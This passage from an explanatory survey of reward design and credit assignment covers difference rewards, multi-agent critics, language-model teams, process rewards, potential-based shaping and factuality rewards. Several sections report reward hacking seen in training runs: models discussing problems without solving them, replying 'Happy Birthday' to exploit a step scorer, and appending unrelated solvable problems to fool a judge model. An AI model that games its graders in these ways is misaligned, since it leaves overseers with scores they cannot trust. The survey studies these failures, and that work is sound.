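| Geometric | 0.372 | 0.309 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| Binomial | 0.516 | 0.511 | 0.255 | 0.176 |
| Poisson | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.263 | 0.421 |
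| Zipf | 0.563 | 0.447 | 0.523 | 0.024 |

The sign-only version did as well as the witness advantage or better on three families but failed on Zipf distributions, where its median error before any subtraction was 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the witness advantage. It failed there because an outcome's frequency among the 63 other answers is either zero or at least 1/63, about 0.016. If the target probability is lower than that, the sign depends only on whether the outcome appeared at all. An outcome with a target probability of 0.001 therefore keeps a positive average signal until the model produces it about 1.1% of the time, 11 times the target.

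Subgroup scores gave a weak signal. A batch of 256 answers had at most four different advantages, and their standard deviation averaged 0.031. But sharing scores may not be the only cause of the poor results. The subgroup runs also trained on one prompt per step, while the others used four. The subgroup score also has a different objective, since it penalizes the random variation in 64 draws. Suppose one outcome has probability 0.9 and 64 rare ones share the remaining 0.1. A model that always gives the common outcome has an error of 0.1 in every subgroup, while a perfect sampler averages 0.106, so the model that never produces the rare outcomes scores better.

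Supervised training on the target probabilities fitted the training distributions even better than the witness advantage did, but it damaged the model's other abilities. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 10 points, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by 23. The witness advantage changed these scores by 0.1 and 1.6 points. Some of the damage may come from the supervised recipe, which the researchers did not tune to preserve those abilities.

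In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on draws from urns and on answers to opinion questions from people in different countries. The witness advantage removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on new prompts of these two kinds. It also removed 61% to 72% when the model had to reproduce the book preferences of demographic groups, a task it had not trained on. This training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

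The witness advantage's lead over subgroup scores was less clear on new distributions. On familiar families other than Zipf with new parameters, it had lower error than subgroup scores in all three training runs. On five new families, it removed 34% to 39% of the excess error across group sizes from 8 to 128, compared with 25% to 31% for subgroup scores, but the confidence intervals overlapped at every size. Arabi and colleagues conclude that a score for the whole group is insufficient. That is strictly true of GRPO with a single group per prompt, but the results on new families show that a model can learn something useful from shared scores when the trainer compares several groups.

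## Team rewards and individual rewards for several agents

The bug-finding agent wrote all ten reports with one policy, so it could not assign different reports to different faults. Ten agents that each have their own policy and file one report can divide up the work. If one agent aims at the easy fault, three at one of the harder faults and two at each of the other three, they find 4.08 distinct faults on average, compared with 3.49 for the best single policy.

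The agents have to learn this division from their rewards. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) describe the general problem in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. A designer has a score for the whole team and must choose a private reward for each learner so that the team scores well when every learner pursues its own reward.

### Factored and learnable rewards

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, compare private rewards by two properties. A private reward is factored if it ranks an agent's possible actions in the same order as the team's score does, given what the other agents do. An agent that raises its factored reward therefore never lowers the team's score. A private reward is more learnable the more it responds to the agent's own action relative to the other agents' actions.

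Suppose two agents are aiming at the same harder fault and one switches to the easy fault. Its chance of filing a valid report rises from 0.5 to 0.95, but the team finds 0.20 fewer distinct faults on average because another agent already covers the easy one. A reward of one point per valid report is therefore not factored, but it is highly learnable because it depends only on the agent's own report.

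A team reward gives every agent the team's score. It is factored by definition but hard to learn from because, like any shared score, it is noisy. Here the score has a standard deviation of about 0.85, so an agent can easily miss a loss of 0.20. Larger teams make this worse. If N agents make independent contributions that add up and vary equally, each agent's own action accounts for only 1/N of the variance in the team's score, or 0.6% with 168 agents.

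### The difference reward

A private reward can be factored and still filter out much of this noise. The difference reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without agent i:

Dᵢ = G(all agents' actions) − G(all actions except agent i's).

It is the marginal contribution from the previous section, applied to separate learners. The second term does not depend on what agent i does. If the agent switches from action a to action b while the others stay the same, that term cancels:

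Dᵢ(b) − Dᵢ(a) = G(b) − G(a).

The agent's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the team's score, which makes the difference reward factored. In the example, this reward averages 0.25 if the agent stays on the harder fault and 0.05 if the agent switches, so the gap is still 0.20. But the standard deviation falls to 0.43 for staying and 0.21 for switching. An agent learning from the team reward would need about six times as many trials to detect the gap equally reliably.

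Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari point out in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* that the same cancellation works for any reward that subtracts a quantity depending only on the other agents' actions. Instead of removing the agent, the designer can replace its action with any fixed default, or subtract the average score over all the actions it might have taken. They call the second version the aristocrat utility and show that, under mild approximations, it is the most learnable reward of this form.

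In a packing problem used to test the difference reward, each of 20 agents chose a bin for one item, and the team tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, the agents used 3.3 bins on average with the difference reward and 7.8 with the team reward.

The choice of default affects how well agents learn. In another of their problems, each agent chose three of four music formats to use. Subtracting the score with the agent using all four worked better than subtracting the score with it using none, although using none is closer to removing the agent.

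### Seven nights at a bar

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer compared three private rewards in a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Every week, each of 168 agents chooses one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors adds x·exp(−x/6) to the team's score. This amount peaks at 2.21 with six visitors and falls towards zero as more come.

Every agent must attend on some night, so the best arrangement overcrowds one night. Six agents attend on each of the other six nights, the remaining 132 attend on the seventh, and the team scores about 13.2.

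Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each night and updates it after each visit. It usually picks nights with high estimates, and its choices become less random over time. The researchers tried three rewards:

- The team reward gives every agent the total score for the week.
- The equal split divides each night's score equally among that night's visitors.
- The difference reward gives each agent the week's score minus the score without its visit.

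The table shows the team's score and the attendance in an example at week 2,000. It also shows the time to converge when all seven nights count.

| Private reward | Team's score | Attendance | Weeks to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Six agents on each of six nights, 132 on the other | Under 220 |
| Team reward | 6.01 | Still short of the best arrangement | 6,500 |
| Equal split | 3.25 | Spread evenly over the week | Score got worse over time |

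With the team reward, the agents eventually reached the best arrangement, but they took more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. When only one night counted towards the score, they took 1,250 weeks with the team reward, five times as long as with the difference reward. By the researchers' measure, the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable. It also required less information, because each agent needed only the attendance on its own night.

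The equal split fails even though its shares add up to the team's score. On a night with x visitors, each visitor's share is exp(−x/6), so an agent gains by moving to a quieter night. Suppose the team has reached the best arrangement and one of the 132 agents moves to a night with six visitors. Its share rises from almost nothing to 0.31, but the six agents already there lose a total of 0.34, so the team's score falls by 0.03. The agent's reward doesn't include the others' loss, so the team doesn't stay in the best arrangement.

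About 24 agents end up attending each night. If one agent then moves to another night, the team's score rises by 0.006, because the night it leaves improves more than the night it joins gets worse. But the agent's own share falls from 0.018 to 0.016, so rewarding it with that share discourages the move. Under the difference reward, the same move raises its reward by 0.006.

If the agents' shares add up to the team reward, the team gains whenever every agent gains. This guarantee doesn't cover a change that helps one agent and hurts others, which is the case that matters when each agent learns separately. For example, if only one night counts, each agent gets a positive share for attending that night and nothing for attending any other. All 168 agents therefore have a reason to attend that night, and if they all do, almost nothing is left to share.

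### Free riding

Under a team reward, an agent that contributes nothing receives the same reward as the agents that did the work. In *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020) study routers sending traffic through a network and describe the familiar risks of lazy agents under a team reward and selfish agents under a local one.

The concern has returned with teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a Thinker, which writes reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. In some pairings the Solver does better alone, but a team reward still gives the Thinker full credit whenever the answer is right.

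A team reward does not systematically train an agent to be idle. If a Thinker agent's text has no effect on the answer, the reward is unrelated to what the Thinker writes, and the updates to its policy average out to zero. The policy drifts at random, with only a weak signal about how to help. Idleness earns an agent more reward if the agent is individually penalized for effort, such as for writing long messages, and the other agents usually succeed without its help.

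Li and colleagues reduce the Thinker's reward by what the Solver earns alone, so the Thinker gets zero credit when it makes no difference. They say this discourages free riding, but they also prove that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Its benefit must therefore come from reducing noise in the gradient estimate, which depends on the solo reward being a good baseline.

The update rule can also cause free riding. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) attributes lazy agents to the form of the training loss in a multi-turn version of GRPO. It proposes measuring each agent's causal influence with a method inspired by Shapley values, and adding a reward for restarting the reasoning when that helps.

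Mixing team and local rewards is a simpler remedy. In the routing study, Mao and colleagues compared a team reward based on the busiest link in the network with a local reward based on the busiest link that a router could send traffic along. On a network of moderate size, training converged in 30% of runs with the team reward, 50% with the local reward and 90% with their sum. On the most complex network, the figures were 10%, 20% and 30%. With only ten runs each, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call their experiments preliminary.

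### Estimating what would have happened

The team's score in the bar problem has a simple formula, so the trainer can remove one agent's visit and recalculate the score. In most tasks, the trainer has to run a separate simulation for each agent, and some environments can't be reset for these extra runs.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced these simulations with a prediction. Their method, COMA, trains a central network, called a critic, to estimate the team's future reward Q for any combination of actions. Each agent's advantage is

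Aᵢ = Q(all actions taken) − average of Q over agent i's possible actions, with the others' actions fixed.

Suppose a unit in a battle can attack or retreat. Given what its teammates are doing, the estimated team reward is 10 if it attacks and 4 if it retreats. If it does each half the time, its baseline is the average, 7, so attacking has an advantage of +3 and retreating −3. This advantage is the aristocrat utility, computed with predicted rewards. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the baseline does not depend on which action the unit took.

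To keep the calculation manageable, the critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one estimate for each action the remaining agent could take. With five agents and ten actions each, the critic needs ten outputs instead of 100,000.

The researchers tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. In battles between teams of five marines, COMA won 81% of the time, compared with 67% for a central critic that gave every agent the same advantage. With a mixture of unit types, COMA won 47% of the time and the central critic won 36%.

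Later comparisons were much less favourable. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested COMA on 11 StarCraft tasks, and it won at most 7% of battles on any of them. MAPPO, a version of proximal policy optimization that does not distinguish between agents' contributions, won at least 39.8% on every task. Individual credit is therefore not enough by itself, and also needs a critic that can estimate how much each agent's action matters, which is harder than predicting how well the team is doing overall.

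### Credit for groups of agents

Factoredness concerns changes by one agent at a time, so a team can get stuck when progress requires two agents to change together. If it takes two robots to lift a crate and neither is lifting, neither robot can raise the team's score alone.

Zhao and Xie's method, MACA, therefore also accounts for groups of agents. For each agent, it combines three baselines and learns how much weight to give each. The first averages the predicted reward over the agent's own actions, as COMA does, and the second averages it over the actions of the whole team. The third averages it over the actions of the agent and those teammates whose situations seem most closely related to its own. An attention network learns how strongly each agent's situation bears on the others' and reselects this group at each time step.

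The table shows the percentage of battles won on the three largest SMACv2 tasks that Zhao and Xie tested. SMACv2 is a StarCraft benchmark with more randomness than its predecessor.

| Ten units per side | MACA | Best other method | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 75.8 | 53.0 | 0.5 |
| Terran | 75.0 | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| Zerg | 62.9 | 39.8 | 1.0 |

On the Protoss task, MACA's win rate fell to 52.5% without the group baseline. With only the whole-team baseline, it was 55.8%, so little of the gain comes from the more elaborate network.

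The group baseline does not change what the team is learning to do. Suppose each of the two robots lifts half the time, and lifting the crate together earns 1. COMA's baseline gives a robot +0.5 if both lift and 0 if it lifts alone. A baseline that averages over both robots' actions gives +0.75 and −0.25. The average signal for lifting is +0.25 in both cases. If the critic's predictions were exact, COMA's signal would be less noisy here, so MACA's advantage probably comes from coping better with an imperfect critic.

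Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, group agents by which ones can affect one another. Their method applies when each agent has a local reward and the team's score is the sum of these rewards. If robot A's action can't affect robot B for three steps, A gets no credit for B's rewards during those steps, but B's later rewards count in full. Leaving out rewards that an agent could not have influenced removes noise without changing the expected gradient.

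The method's benefit depends on how much the agents interact. According to the theoretical bound, N agents that never affect one another need 1/N as many samples as they would with the full team reward. If every agent immediately affects every other, the method is the same as using the team reward.

The researchers trained a model to infer these links in a foraging game where agents must sometimes cooperate to collect food. Independent learners using the inferred links typically scored 0.89, compared with 0.68 for the team reward and 0.66 for local rewards. The method brought no improvement on SMAClite, a simplified StarCraft benchmark. It assumes that agents influence one another mainly through their actions and that each agent's own observations show who can affect it. If the method misses a link, the agent ignores some of its effect on others, as it would under a selfish reward.

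### Teams of language models

An agent in a language-model team may write a whole page of text, so a trainer can't list its possible actions. But text is easy to replay. Three methods from 2026 find each agent's contribution in different ways.

The solo baseline of Li and colleagues is the simplest, since it only requires the Solver to answer without the Thinker. It can't remove the Solver in the same way, because the team would then have no final answer. Compared with a team reward, the solo baseline raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for four models trained with GRPO. Results on other benchmarks were mixed, and one model lost 12.5 points on AMC23, a small set of competition problems. The method also used extra checks of answers, so the comparison did not control for the amount of computation.

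In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) keep every agent but replace one message. Their method, C3, restores the conversation to the point before the message, samples alternatives and lets the rest of the team finish from each one. The resulting estimate of the message's effect is unbiased if the transcript records everything that affects later agents. Hidden memory or a changed web page would violate this condition.

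These replays ranked alternatives much more accurately than a critic's predictions did. With four continuations per message, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 new continuations, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. A two-agent maths team trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.5% when trained with a shared score and 69.3% with a critic. All three methods used the same number of completed runs per problem.

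The evidence for longer chains is weaker. The researchers checked whether two halves of the replay data gave the same ranking of the first agent's messages. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The decline was mostly because the first message made less difference to the final result in longer chains, which left little to rank. Longer chains also need more replays, because each message must be replayed separately.

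Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) avoid replays in *COSAC* by fitting a simple model to the scores the team has already earned. The model treats the team's score as a sum of contributions, one per agent. To judge an action, the trainer samples how later agents would respond and uses the model to predict the score. They compared COSAC with a shared score and C3 in simulated teams where agents acted one after another, giving each method the same number of reward evaluations. The table shows regret, a measure of the reward lost during training.

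| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared score | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.102 |

The shared score was best for two agents, and COSAC's advantage grew with team size. C3 did worst because it used much of its budget on replays and could make fewer updates.

A sum of separate contributions fails when actions matter only in combination. In one test, two agents earned +1 if they both chose odd numbers or both chose even ones, and −1 otherwise, so the value of each agent's choice depended on the other's. COSAC's regret was 0.144, worse than the 0.104 obtained with the shared score. Adding a term for each pair of actions reduced COSAC's regret to 0.084, but the number of such terms grows quickly if larger groups of agents depend on one another.

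COSAC's results with language models are less decisive. In a four-agent programming team, average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with a shared score. One of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of that gain, and the two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs. In a team answering science questions, COSAC had a higher final reward than the shared score (0.910 against 0.838) when the agents had to agree on the right answer. When the reward depended on how many agents were correct, the shared score finished slightly ahead (0.922 against 0.903), but the difference was within the margin of error.

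## Scoring the parts of one output

When a model writes a long answer on its own, each step builds on the earlier ones, much as each message did in the agent teams. The trainer can give a single outcome reward for the finished result, such as the final answer to a maths problem, or a process reward for each intermediate step.

An outcome reward stays close to what the designer wants, but it gives little guidance. If nine good steps precede a mistake, the simplest methods make all ten steps less likely. A process reward can single out the mistake, but someone or something has to judge every step. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) points out that PRM800K, the most widely used collection of human judgements, needed 800,000 step labels to cover 12,000 problems. Trainers therefore often use a model to score the steps, but this adds scores that training can raise without improving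 the answer.

### Sum, mean and minimum

The trainer also needs a rule for combining the step scores, such as taking their sum, mean or minimum. Suppose a scorer gives the three steps of an answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, because the third contains an error. The table shows how four changes to the answer affect the result under each rule.

| Answer | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
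| Add three trivial steps, each scored 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.2 |
| Correct the third step, raising its score to 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Delete the third step | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Write one safe step and stop | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Under the sum, padding the answer adds 2.7 points, while correcting the error adds only 0.7. Under the mean, padding still raises the score, and deleting the difficult step raises it as much as correcting it does. Under the minimum, padding adds nothing, but a corrected answer scores the same as one that omits the difficult step.

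The sum and the mean rank answers differently because the model decides how many steps to write. If every answer had the same number of steps, the two rankings would be identical.

The sum also depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 1 from every score gives −0.1, −0.1 and −0.8, for a total of −1.0. Padding now lowers the total to −1.3. Deleting the third step raises it to −0.2, while correcting that step raises it only to −0.3. Summing therefore favours long answers when the scores are positive and short ones when they are negative.

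### Thinking without solving

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares the sum and the minimum of step scores when training models to solve maths problems. The step scores, used as rewards, come from a scorer trained on PRM800K. The paper's method, PURE, uses the minimum.

Under the sum rule, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones. Under PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get nothing. PURE approximates this by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with T set to 0.1 and the weights adding up to 1, so low scores count most. For the example above, the weighted scores add up to 0.201 before padding and 0.203 after it, close to the true minimum of 0.2.

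One nine-step answer from their training runs shows why the rule matters. The first three steps only discussed how to approach the problem, and the scorer rated them highly. The solution began at the fourth step, and the first error came at the fifth. Without baselines, the sum rule gave the first step a signal of +2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07. Training on these signals makes discussing the problem more likely and attempting a solution less likely. The minimum rule gave the same two steps −0.14 and −0.32, so it discouraged the whole answer and penalized the first error most.

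With summed scores, models learned to discuss problems without solving them. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding checked final answers for some of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. When the minimum score was used instead of the sum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps.

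The next table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, in percent. For the last column, 800 of the 8,000 training problems had a known answer, and the model received an extra reward for matching it.

| Base model | Before training | Checked answers only | Minimum of step scores | Minimum, with 10% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
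| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The runs that used step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps as the run that used only checked answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

The 53.3% score is 5 points higher than the score with checked answers alone, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems. The other two models have smaller leads, of 3.8 and 2.7 points, but these depend much less on AMC23.

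Using the minimum also delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. In every run that used step scores alone, the model eventually found another way to raise them, at about training step 270 in the run that Cheng and colleagues plot. It began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer gave these replies high scores because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, and so can't detect that no solution will follow. These replies match the last row of the earlier table, where an answer has no bad part because it has hardly any parts. The reported results come from the best saved version of each model, so the 49.3% depends on stopping training in time. When 10% of the answers were checked, training remained stable.

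Checked answers also have weaknesses. In another run, with the process rewards doubled, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses that happened to contain the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Splitting and merging steps

Rahman and colleagues tested several ways of using step judgements, and two of them led models to change the number of steps in opposite directions. Their scorer is a language model that marks each step correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was

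0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the verdict is "correct", otherwise 0).

The first part of the reward is a mean over steps, and the model learned to raise it by adding steps. It used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later, when it spread simple additions over several steps. If the scorer marks one step wrong in each version, the longer solution earns only 0.011 more. But these runs used GRPO, whose rescaling magnifies such small differences when all the solutions in a group get the same verdict, as it did with variety bonuses.

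Another reward gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps, so a fully correct solution earned 1 in total regardless of length. The model learned to put the whole solution into a single step. The baseline helps to explain this. The trainer subtracted the average step reward, μ, from each step's reward, then credited each step with the sum of the results from that step onward. For a correct solution with K steps, the first step's signal is therefore proportional to 1 − Kμ. If μ is 0.1, this is 0.9 for a one-step solution and zero for a ten-step solution. Cheng and colleagues saw the same collapse to one step when they subtracted a baseline once per step, and avoided it by subtracting the baseline per token.

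These failures occurred without a penalty on the number of steps. The best method in the comparison used step judgements only to decide which steps received the verdict's signal. It reinforced only the correct steps of successful solutions and discouraged only the incorrect steps of failed ones. It averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when every step received the signal. Without the step penalty, it too led to ever longer solutions, because the scorer missed most of the errors in long solutions.

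Having the scorer judge each step can help even when the reward depends only on its final verdict. When the scorer explained its judgement of each step before giving a verdict, the model trained on that verdict averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks. Training on known answers gave 43.9%, and training with a scorer that marked the steps without explanations gave 44.1%. The verdict is still an outcome reward, but the scorer has to examine the reasoning before reaching it.

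A verdict from a model can also be exploited. When the researchers didn't restrict the format, the model being trained learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The scorer judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell almost to zero. Requiring a single final answer with nothing after it prevented this.

### Process rewards on long tasks

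Step scores can help most when a task is long and one final score must cover many good and bad decisions. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* by training Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The four kinds of task were choosing shots, ordering them, cutting them to length, and adding sound and transitions. Before training, the model averaged 87 turns on the last kind and 15 to 22 on the others.

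The outcome reward scored the finished edit, using automatic comparisons with the real trailer, a judge model or both. For the process reward, a different model scored every turn. Each turn's advantage was

A = A_outcome + λ A_process,

where the process part compared the turn's score with the scores at the same point in other attempts. The researchers tried a constant λ of 0.5, and also a schedule that began at 0.5 and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

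| Measure | Before training | Outcome only | Constant process weight | Weight reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Cutting to length | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Overall | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61 | 52 | 166 | 100 |
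| Attempts stopped by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With a constant weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent inspected more frames and reasoned at greater length, which the judge of individual turns scored highly, but the agent often ran out of turns or tokens before delivering anything. This probably happened because the judge scored each turn separately, so another careful inspection could score well even if it used up turns or tokens the agent needed to finish.

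Reducing the weight to zero kept much of the early benefit. The gain over outcome rewards alone came mostly from the longest task, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. On the other three tasks, the two methods averaged 0.568 and 0.559. This may be because a single score for the whole attempt gives the wrong credit to more turns when good and bad ones are mixed. A judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns good and 36% bad on the longest task, compared with 43% to 55% good and 9% to 12% bad on the others. However, the researchers chose the schedule after watching the run with the constant weight and tested on only 81 tasks from six films, so another task may need a different schedule.

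More detailed feedback does not always help. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model to imitate, token by token, a copy of itself that could see hints. The overall score barely changed, at 0.277, when the hints were the reference answers, but fell to 0.044 when they were suggestions for each turn.

A trainer can also learn step scores from outcomes, without asking a judge what a good step looks like. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second model to assign higher probability to successful attempts than to failed ones. A step's reward is then

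β log(probability under the second model / probability under the agent's previous policy).

A step earns a positive reward if it is more typical of success than the agent's recent behaviour. The trainer updates the second model along with the agent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% when the same training algorithm used only outcome rewards. On a box-pushing puzzle, the figures were 91.7% and 86.3%. The agents also took fewer steps to finish, whereas those in the video-editing study took more steps when the weight was constant.

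### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers knew about this problem long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported training a simulated cyclist with a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with simple numbers. An agent loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then nets +2 and a move back −1, so the agent can go back and forth forever and earn 1 point per round. If it also loses 3 points for each move back, it loses 2 points per round, the same as without the bonus.

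Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), which is a number for every state s. For a written answer, the state is the prompt and everything written so far. The step from state s to state s′ then earns an additional reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

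where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Language-model trainers often set it to 1.

The proof is short. Over an output with T steps, the discounted additional rewards add up to

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

summed over t from 0 to T − 1, because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of a finished output is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The starting state is the prompt, which is the same for every answer. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of all answers by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

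Suppose Φ estimates the chance of ending with a right answer. It starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6 and then 0.7 over two good steps, and falls to 0.2 after an error. These steps earn +0.1, +0.1 and −0.5, and finishing the answer earns −0.2, for a total of −0.5. Adding trivial steps after the error earns nothing if the estimate stays at 0.2. If those steps wrongly raise the estimate to 0.9, they earn +0.7, but finishing then earns −0.9 instead of −0.2, so the total is still −0.5.

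The guarantee therefore holds even if the potential is wrong, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) emphasizes. A bad potential can slow learning, but it can't make a worse answer optimal. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that the potential must be zero at the end and that the shaping formula must use the same discount factor as the rest of the reward. A trainer who omits the final deduction rewards the model for answers that merely look promising when they stop.

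Most step rewards don't have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus given at every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed finish, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempt is best. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that rewarding particular patterns of action can change the best policy, and its experiments reward only the quality of the final result.

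Shaping has no effect if the trainer adds up an answer's step rewards and gives every token the total. The total for every answer to the prompt shifts by the same −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group mean removes the shift. Shaping matters when each step gets credit only for the rewards from that step onward. With γ = 1, a step taken from state s then gets the final reward minus Φ(s). If the answer in the example is wrong and earns zero, its three steps get −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7, so the step with the error gets the largest penalty. Φ(s) depends only on the text before the step, so it serves as the step's baseline.

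GRPO complicates this because it rescales rewards within each group. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, defines its step signal as a difference in potentials but applies it with GRPO's rescaling. The paper therefore uses the theorem to justify the design, not to guarantee anything about the trained model.

Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds if it does. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the trainer updates the potential along with the policy. The proof suggests that these claims are compatible, because the terms cancel if the value added on entering a state is the same one subtracted on leaving it. A trainer can therefore update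 the potential between answers, but recalculating it partway through an answer leaves a remainder that the model could exploit.

Ng and colleagues also show that if a bonus depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and doesn't have this form, it changes the best policy in at least some environments. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this result doesn't rule out all other bonuses. It describes some that depend on the whole history of earlier bonuses and still preserve the best policy in tasks that end.

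### True claims and missing claims

Shaping relies on an outcome reward that already measures what the designer wants. A biography or a medical explanation has no single final answer that can be right or wrong, so the designer may have to build the outcome reward from scores for separate claims. The way those scores are combined then determines which claims increase the reward when included.

The simplest score is precision, the fraction of claims that are true. Like any mean, it rewards leaving out risky parts, and an answer with a single claim that is certain to be true scores 100%. If nine of an answer's ten claims are true, adding another raises expected precision only if the new claim is more than 90% likely to be true.

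Awarding one point per true claim has the opposite effect, since any claim with some chance of being true is worth including. If each false claim also loses c points, a claim that is true with probability q adds q − c(1−q) points on average. This is positive if q exceeds the threshold c/(1+c), which is 0.8 when c is 4. The threshold doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. But a true claim still earns a full point even if it is obvious and irrelevant.

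*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combines three terms to balance these pressures. If an answer makes T claims and F of them are true, its reward is

F/(T+1) + λ log(1+F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

The first term is close to precision, but adding 1 to T lowers the score of very short answers. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5, and an answer with ten claims, all true, scores 0.91. The second term rewards detail, but each additional claim adds less than the one before. The third discourages irrelevant padding, because the judge considers relevance and overall quality.

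The weight λ sets how many errors are acceptable in exchange for more detail. For example, one answer might make five claims, all true, and another 20 claims, 16 of them true. The short answer scores higher on the first term, by 0.83 to 0.76, and the long one scores higher on the logarithm, by 2.83 to 1.79. If the judge scores them equally, the long answer gets the higher total reward whenever λ is above about 0.07. The formula doesn't determine the right λ, so the designer has to decide whether 11 more true claims justify four false ones.

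Training for both goals at once is also difficult. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reproduced this kind of reward with a smaller training budget. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of requests for factual answers. These gains were about a tenth of the published ones, and the level of detail fell instead of rising. On short factual questions, the trained model's answers were almost five times as long as the base model's. The smaller budget may account for much of the shortfall, so the result doesn't refute the original, but it suggests that the reward needs a good deal of training before precision and detail improve together.

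Counting true claims doesn't measure whether an answer includes the ones the user needs. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compares a reward for avoiding unsupported claims with rewards that also check the answer against a list of required and optional points for each question. Such a list reveals omissions, but someone has to write it before training.

### Rubrics

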